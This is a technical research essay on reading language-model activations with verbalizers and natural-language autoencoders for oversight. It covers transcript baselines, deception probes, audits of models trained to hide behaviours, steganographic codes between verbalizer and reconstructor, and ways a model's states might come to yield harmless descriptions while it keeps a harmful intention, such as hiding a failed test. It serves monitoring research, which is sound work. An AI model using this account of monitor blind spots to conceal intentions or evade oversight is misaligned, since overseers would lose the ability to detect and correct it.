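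A claim is settled if it is true in every computation consistent with what the overseer has read. Reading more can only rule out computations, so it may settle more claims, and those already settled stay settled. If the overseer already has the transcript, the activation can therefore help only with claims that the transcript doesn't settle alone but the two settle together. A description made from the activation can't settle any claim about the target model that the activation itself doesn't settle.

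An overseer who reads the activation without the transcript may do worse, because the activation may not contain every detail of the conversation. Someone who read the conversation might have solved Denamganaï's test of slightly falsified descriptions without an NLA, but Denamganaï has not run that comparison.

The argument is about what a perfect reader could conclude. Real readers do much worse, which is why Qwen3-8B could answer Bazzani and Mossing's questions about passages more accurately from descriptions than from the passages themselves. Most evidence also makes a claim more or less likely without proving or disproving it.

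Anwar and colleagues reach a similar limit using probabilities. An ideal reader of activations can beat an ideal reader of the text by at most

accuracy gain ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*;*H*|text))

with the information measured in nats. If the activation adds 0.01 bits to the text, it can raise accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. A reader with the weights and unlimited time would gain nothing, so in practice access helps when the reader can't work out what the transcript implies, or doesn't know something that training put into the weights.

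### What benchmarks found with a transcript baseline

High scores can mislead when nobody has checked how well a reader could do with the transcript alone. Denamganaï describes work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes separated deceptive from honest responses by Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. But the deception was visible in the transcripts or the chain of thought, and the probes partly responded to conversations about deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five of their NLA tests, which they used only to compare NLAs with each other.

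According to Denamganaï, Parrack and colleagues (2025) compared a monitor that saw a deception probe's scores with a baseline, the same monitor without them. The scores helped only weakly, and they made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to tell whether the model was lying. The scores could add nothing there, so any noise in them could only do harm. Denamganaï also discusses a study of seven kinds of lie by Kretschmar and colleagues, which found that every detector did worst where the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie. Access to internal states could in principle help most in those cases, so the detectors may have relied heavily on the visible text.

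*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had been further trained to deny it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations.

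The five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, success stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

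The baseline in *AuditBench* is more demanding than a fixed transcript because the agent could ask the model anything. A tool might reveal something missing from a transcript but little that good questioning wouldn't uncover. The results also don't show that the activations lacked the information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools whose output pointed to the hidden behavior often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't tell signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Readers given an activation can also fail to use the information in it, so a comparison of readers with and without the activation should include readers trained for the task.

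Karvonen and colleagues' study of prompt edits, where no tool beat the transcript, fits the same pattern.

### States with known answers

To measure anything that involves a specific fact, researchers need cases where somebody knows the answer. When the fact is a model's intention or suspicion, they usually have to cause that state themselves. Denamganaï proposes three ways to do this, each realistic in some respects and artificial in others.

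The simplest method is to plant the state with an instruction. Researchers tell the model to mislead the user, then remove the instruction from the transcript the reader sees. The resulting behavior can be natural, but the intention came from text, so a verbalizer that mentions deception may be repeating the instruction without detecting any intention.

Steering can test whether a verbalizer picks up information that isn't in the transcript. Researchers run the same conversation twice and add a vector for some trait, such as dishonesty, to the activations in one run. The transcript is the same in both runs, so a verbalizer that identifies the steered run more often than chance must be using the activations. But the added vector may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, and a verbalizer could detect the vector even if the model never acts on it. Researchers should therefore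 sample continuations to confirm that the behavior changed, and check that the steered activations still resemble the ones the verbalizer was trained on.

Model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden goal or secret, most closely resemble a problem that arises by accident. How readable they are depends strongly on how researchers train them, as the gap between the two groups in *AuditBench* shows. The label can also be wrong, and Denamganaï cites work by Cooney and colleagues in which many models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said.

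### A protocol for one fact

Suppose an overseer wants to know how well descriptions reveal that a coding agent intends to hide a failed test. The following protocol combines the measurements.

1. Choose a reading point, such as the first token of the agent's turn after a test fails. Define the intention by behavior. The agent counts as hiding the failure if at least 80 of 100 sampled continuations fail to report it, and as open if at most 20 do.
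2. Collect 2,000 transcripts that stop at this point and run each one twice. Steer one run toward concealment and add a random vector of the same length to the other. Keep a transcript only if both runs behave as intended, so that the transcript itself gives no clue to the answer.
3. Divide the transcripts into a training set and a test set, keeping both runs of a transcript together.
4. Describe and rebuild each activation. Record the FVE, the effect of putting the rebuilt activation back, and the scores of the three probes.
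5. Train three readers from the same base model. Give one the transcript, one the transcript and description, and one the transcript, description and activation.
6. Set each reader's alarm threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations from ordinary use trigger it. Then measure how many cases of concealment it catches in the test set.
7. Repeat the test, without retraining the readers, on a model organism that learned to hide failures.

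The reader with only the transcript should have a log loss of about 1 bit. A clearly lower loss would mean that the transcripts reveal the answer. If adding the description brings the loss to 0.60 bits and adding the activation brings it to 0.25, the description supplied 0.40 of the 0.75 bits that these readers could use, or a little over half. The random vectors in the second step keep a reader from succeeding just by noticing that someone has changed the activation.

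Denamganaï, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, suggests setting the threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations raise a false alarm. The same threshold has to work for all conversations, whereas a test that ranks several descriptions of one conversation in effect allows a different threshold for each conversation. The set of harmless conversations must be large, because with 10 false alarms in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

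Even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false. If the agent hides a failure in one conversation in 1,000 and the reader catches 60% of these cases, then 100,000 conversations produce 60 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. About 6% of the alarms would be real, so the overseer would need a second check for each.

### Facts nobody thought to label

The protocol can find only the omission it was designed to look for. To search more widely, an overseer can generate a list of concepts from the activation and check which ones the description leaves out. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, one way to generate such a list. It finds words that the activation makes the model more likely to output and has the model extend them into longer phrases. It then scores each phrase by how closely the model's representation of it matches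 the activation.

In one example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other. A description of only the puzzle and the answer would have left out this difference.

The overseer could score the same phrases against both the original activation and the rebuilt one. The phrases whose scores drop most are the best candidates for lost content. But the method can't score a phrase it never generates. Gong and colleagues tested five models on 2,400 prompts with a known hidden concept. The concept ranked in the top ten in an average of 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on the tool that supplied the first words. When they added the right concept to the list, it ranked in the top ten 80.2% to 98.8% of the time.

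The verbalizer could also describe the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues showed that NLAs can describe some differences between activations but didn't test this one. Since a verbalizer can write fluently about noise, the overseer should look for themes that appear more often in these descriptions than in descriptions of unrelated differences.

A test based on behavior needs no list of concepts. The overseer runs the model from the same point many times, half with the original activations and half with activations rebuilt from the descriptions at every position in the layer. A judge model gets pairs of continuations, one of each kind, and picks the one it thinks came from the rebuilt activations. If it is right more than half the time on new conversations, the descriptions have lost or distorted something that affects behavior, and the pairs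 it gets right may show what. If it isn't, the loss probably has little effect in those conversations, but the test would miss the loss of a plan that waits for a trigger unless the trigger appeared.

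## Could a model shape its states so that descriptions look harmless?

Tests with planted intentions measure how well a verbalizer describes states that haven't adapted to it. States could adapt if, for example, a developer rewarded a model whenever descriptions of its activations contained nothing alarming. The model might then keep a harmful intention while the verbalizer described only routine work. Descriptions omit enough to make this possible, but something like that reward would still have to cause the states to adapt.

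### Three sources of a harmless description

Suppose a coding agent intends to hide a failed test, but the verbalizer's description mentions only debugging. This may be because the verbalizer's training never rewarded it for mentioning concealment, in which case a different verbalizer might report the intention.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor may also share a private code. The verbalizer could add a false detail to its sentence about debugging, and the reconstructor could have learned to treat that detail as a sign of concealment. The reconstruction would then be accurate, but a human reader would learn nothing about the intention.

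In both cases the target model has done nothing unusual. NLA training keeps it frozen, so it can't adapt to the verbalizer. The target contributes to the harmless description only if its own training has changed its states so that the verbalizer describes an intention to hide the failure as ordinary debugging. An overseer would read the same sentence in all three cases, but only the third would call for investigating the target's training.

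### Whether a verbalizer would report honestly

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even if the target is deceptive. Training rewards the verbalizer for conveying as much of the activation as it can and does not reward it for protecting the target's goals. Leaving out a prominent intention would make the reconstruction worse.

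The audit of the reward-exploiting Haiku 3.5 gives this some support, since reward-model bias generally appeared more often in the verbalizer's descriptions as NLA training went on. But the model had learned to conceal its goal from users, which is different from learning to misdescribe a vector.

The main reason for doubt is that the reward hardly depends on any single claim. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each one to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. Dingeto treats the 2% figure as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Still, a verbalizer that misreported one intention would probably lose little reward.

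Even with a weak penalty for lying, the verbalizer would give deliberately false descriptions only if it had inherited a tendency to do so from the target and that tendency had survived both the warm start and reinforcement learning. When a description omits an intention, limited space and the verbalizer's habits are simpler explanations than deception.

### Tests for private codes

Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text, a private code that the reconstructor could use but people couldn't. After a warm start, any code would have to be hidden in readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points, which changed their form but kept their meaning. If the reconstructor had relied on exact words or their order, FVE would have dropped sharply.

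Altering the descriptions reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, and the gap between original and altered descriptions didn't widen during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text caused larger losses, which may have grown late in training. But those changes also remove content, so the losses aren't clear evidence of a code hidden in the wording. In a rewording test on a Qwen NLA, Denamganaï also found little dependence on exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough optimization would probably produce a code eventually.

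These tests can't detect a code that gives ordinary words the wrong meanings instead of using unusual wording. A verbalizer that swapped "cat" and "dog" would pass them, because translating its descriptions into French would keep the swap.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on template-generated stories and market scenes, where the truth of every claim was known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. In one case, the code was a claim about a detail that the target hadn't yet read. The activation couldn't have contained that detail, so the verbalizer's sentence was carrying other information.

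To expose the codes, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer. Among claims about the details that carried codes, the share that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

It is unclear how common such codes are in full-size NLAs, which have a much richer language and a penalty that keeps them close to ordinary prose. When Anurin exchanged descriptions between models, the other model's reconstructor kept a good part of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which is partly reassuring. The rest could have been lost because the descriptions used a private code or because the models differ.

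### The steganographic gap

Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* measures it by comparing how much a text helps two readers. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel has similar abilities but doesn't know it. For each reader, the usable information *I* is how much the text improves its best average score on a task, which can be accuracy instead of log loss. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

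Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

Dividing Δ by *I*(receiver) gives the share of the useful content that only the receiver can use. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track coin flips in codewords. This share was 0.92 when the sentinel had not learned the codewords and about zero when the sentinel was the same model as the receiver. A sentinel given more time to reason began to work out the code, which narrowed the gap.

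For an NLA, the receiver could be the reconstructor paired with the verbalizer and the sentinel an independent one, with FVE as the score. Without a description, both can only guess the average activation, so they score 0. If the paired reconstructor reaches 0.70 with the description and the independent one 0.60, the gap is 0.10, or 14% of what the paired reconstructor gains from the description. The independent reconstructor has to be equally capable, or the gap will partly reflect its lower capability.

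The result also depends on the task. A code for one yes-or-no intention would hardly affect FVE, so an overseer worried about concealment should score the readers on predicting concealment. The method can also miss a message whose effects come after the test ends.

A gap near zero doesn't rule out a shaped target. If the target's states lead the verbalizer to write the same text whether or not the agent intends to hide a failure, neither reader can detect the intention from that text.

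### Many states with the same description

The argument that a target's states could be shaped starts from the fact that there are far more possible states than possible descriptions. An activation of Qwen2.5-7B, stored as 3,584 numbers of 16 bits each, can take 2^57,344 values. A 150-token description can take at most about 2^2,600, even if any sequence of tokens is allowed. If a verbalizer always wrote its most likely description, an average of at least 2^54,744 possible states would share each description.

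Almost none of those states ever occur, so counting alone doesn't show that two realistic states will share a description. But realistic descriptions also leave out a lot. Denamganaï points out that many different accounts can be true of one activation, and that the same account can be true of many activations. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them. NLA training compares each reconstruction with a single activation and doesn't require the description to rule out similar ones.

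Sharing a description becomes a problem when the omitted part affects behavior. Suppose two activations have the same description and therefore the same reconstruction *ĥ*:

*h*₁ = *ĥ* + *r*₁

*h*₂ = *ĥ* + *r*₂

If the model's choice depends on a score *w*·*h*, the two scores differ by

*w*·*h*₁ − *w*·*h*₂ = *w*·(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The whole difference comes from the residuals *r*₁ and *r*₂, which the description doesn't convey. In the Gaussian example, the variable for suspicion of a test had a variance of 0.25 and received no bits. Two activations that differ only in this variable, with 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second, would therefore give the overseer the same description. If later layers multiply the variable by 6 to set the log-odds of following the rules, the model follows them 95% of the time in the first state and 5% in the second.

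Better training could make descriptions more specific. Chen (2026) observes in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that ordinary NLA training gives two descriptions the same best possible reward if the activations they fit have the same average, even if those activations are spread quite differently. For example, one description might fit states with either a strong or a very weak suspicion, while the other fits only states with a moderate one. Chen's Flow-NLA models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, so its training can reward descriptions that capture this difference. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it remained as useful as ordinary NLAs while limiting the growth of false claims and bad writing. Many states would still share each description, but they might be more alike.

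### What the argument leaves out

If two states have the same description but lead to different behavior, the description has simply left something out, which happens even when a model isn't shaping its states. For a model to escape notice reliably, its harmful states would have to get harmless descriptions repeatedly.

The omitted part would also have to keep driving the behavior, and it might not. In one of Dingeto's experiments, a probe could easily read certain content from the activation, but replacing the activation hardly changed what the model did. If the omitted part does drive behavior, an overseer could detect the omission by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model, which should change its actions.

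A long task makes concealment harder. If the agent's intention affects 300 activations and each activation's description has an independent 1% chance of mentioning it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The overseer would still have to take that description seriously.

Something would also have to lead the model to states that a verbalizer would describe in harmless terms. A model trained only on its answers gets no signal about which states those are. Its training data may include text about verbalizers, but that wouldn't teach it how a particular verbalizer responds to particular vectors, or give it the control it would need over its own activations.

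Finally, the descriptions would have to keep looking harmless after researchers retrained the verbalizer on the model's states. Tools that read activations often fail after a model changes, usually for harmless reasons. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for properties such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without changing the probes. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of update. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of cases. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the updates had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

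A probe can also fail because of its original training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on conversations where the model is expected to tell the truth. In those conversations, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the probe may learn to detect either one. If the probe then fails when the model is told to lie, the model may not have hidden anything.

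Retraining helps a verbalizer less reliably than it helps a probe, because a probe learns from labels for the property of interest. A retrained verbalizer would recover information that had only moved within the model's states, but it could still leave out the same small component.

### How training pressures differ

If descriptions never influence training, a model's states can still become less readable, but nothing specifically favors states that produce harmless descriptions. That pressure starts when a developer uses descriptions to choose between models, and it is much greater when the developer rewards a model for harmless descriptions.

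A post titled *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models by randomly chosen methods and discards each one that fails, the chance that the first to pass is aligned is

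(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

If the developer instead trains a model to pass, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, the chance of misalignment probably stays near 10%. The training would mostly make misalignment undetectable without removing it.

Discarding failures is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer would need five to six training runs on average. It also helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. According to the post, if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises to just 2%. The calculation also assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently, but most of them might fail together.

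When a developer selects among models by their descriptions, the model with the least alarming descriptions may be the best behaved, or it may be the one the verbalizer describes least accurately. A developer who uses each result to decide what to try next is also searching for models that pass, which is closer to training than discarding models at random is.

Directly rewarding harmless descriptions puts the most pressure on the target model to shape its states. The model can earn the reward by giving up a harmful intention or by changing its states so that the verbalizer no longer mentions the intention, and the reward is the same either way. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the usual objection that optimizing against an interpreted thought also optimizes against interpretability. In some experiments, training against monitors of internal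 states has made those monitors less reliable.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training could avoid this outcome and produce honest behavior if it combined a strong enough penalty from a deception detector with a strong enough limit on how far the model could move from its starting point. It also found that internal representations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the detector was part of the reward, so leaving a detector out of the reward doesn't keep it accurate.

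Some researchers reject a strict rule against training on such signals. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on selection, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, and that some signals are better used in training and others held in reserve. The case for holding descriptions of internal states in reserve seems strong, because if they stopped being reliable, an overseer would have few other ways to check an intention the model never writes down.

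A developer can also train the target to be easier to read without rewarding any particular answer. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the target's training and rewards the target for keeping chosen facts readable. In the small language model Pythia-160M, this raised a new probe's AUROC for 64 chosen words from about 0.8 to at least 0.97, with little or no loss in the model's ability to predict text. But in the template experiments, training the target to resemble its own reconstructions removed information that probes had been able to read, although the model predicted text as well as before.

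### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to keep descriptions out of every training reward. This is easier for now because NLAs take so much compute that Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Verbalizers that need less compute would make descriptions easier to use in rewards, and developers can also break the rule by accident. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, discusses chain-of-thought reasoning that was exposed to grading pressure. The same could happen to descriptions if, for instance, a grader received a log that included them.

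An overseer can also reserve a second reader of the activations for a final check. If the overseer consulted it repeatedly during development, the developer would be selecting models by its results too. Suppose two readers each miss 40% of harmful intentions. Only 16% will get past both if their misses are independent, but the second reader adds nothing if they miss the same cases. Two NLAs with the same kind of warm start would probably share many omissions, so a probe or an activation oracle is a better second reader than another NLA.

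Dingeto tested whether a probe on the activation could serve as a second check when an adversary tampered with the description. The adversary replaced true words with false ones selected to barely lower the reconstruction score, which removed about 87% of the score's usual penalty for a false word. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in the model trained with RECAP, but only 0.51, no better than guessing, in the ordinary model. The advantage was limited to words that developers had chosen in advance to keep readable, and without continued training those words became less readable within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

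Refitting every reader after each stage of training deals with ordinary drift. Duan aligned the updated model's activations with the old ones, without new labels, and this repaired all 111 stale cases selected for repair. Those updates were routine fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for a model trained against its monitors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. Heavy further training made one released verbalizer unusable.

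Checking the residual, the part of an activation that can't be rebuilt from its description, addresses the problem of two activations sharing a description, because any difference between them must be there. Probes trained on the residual can look for a hidden intention, but they need labeled examples, and examples that researchers planted may not resemble an intention that arose during ordinary training. Comparing the model's behavior with the original and rebuilt activations needs no labels, but it can miss an intention that affects behavior only when a trigger is present.
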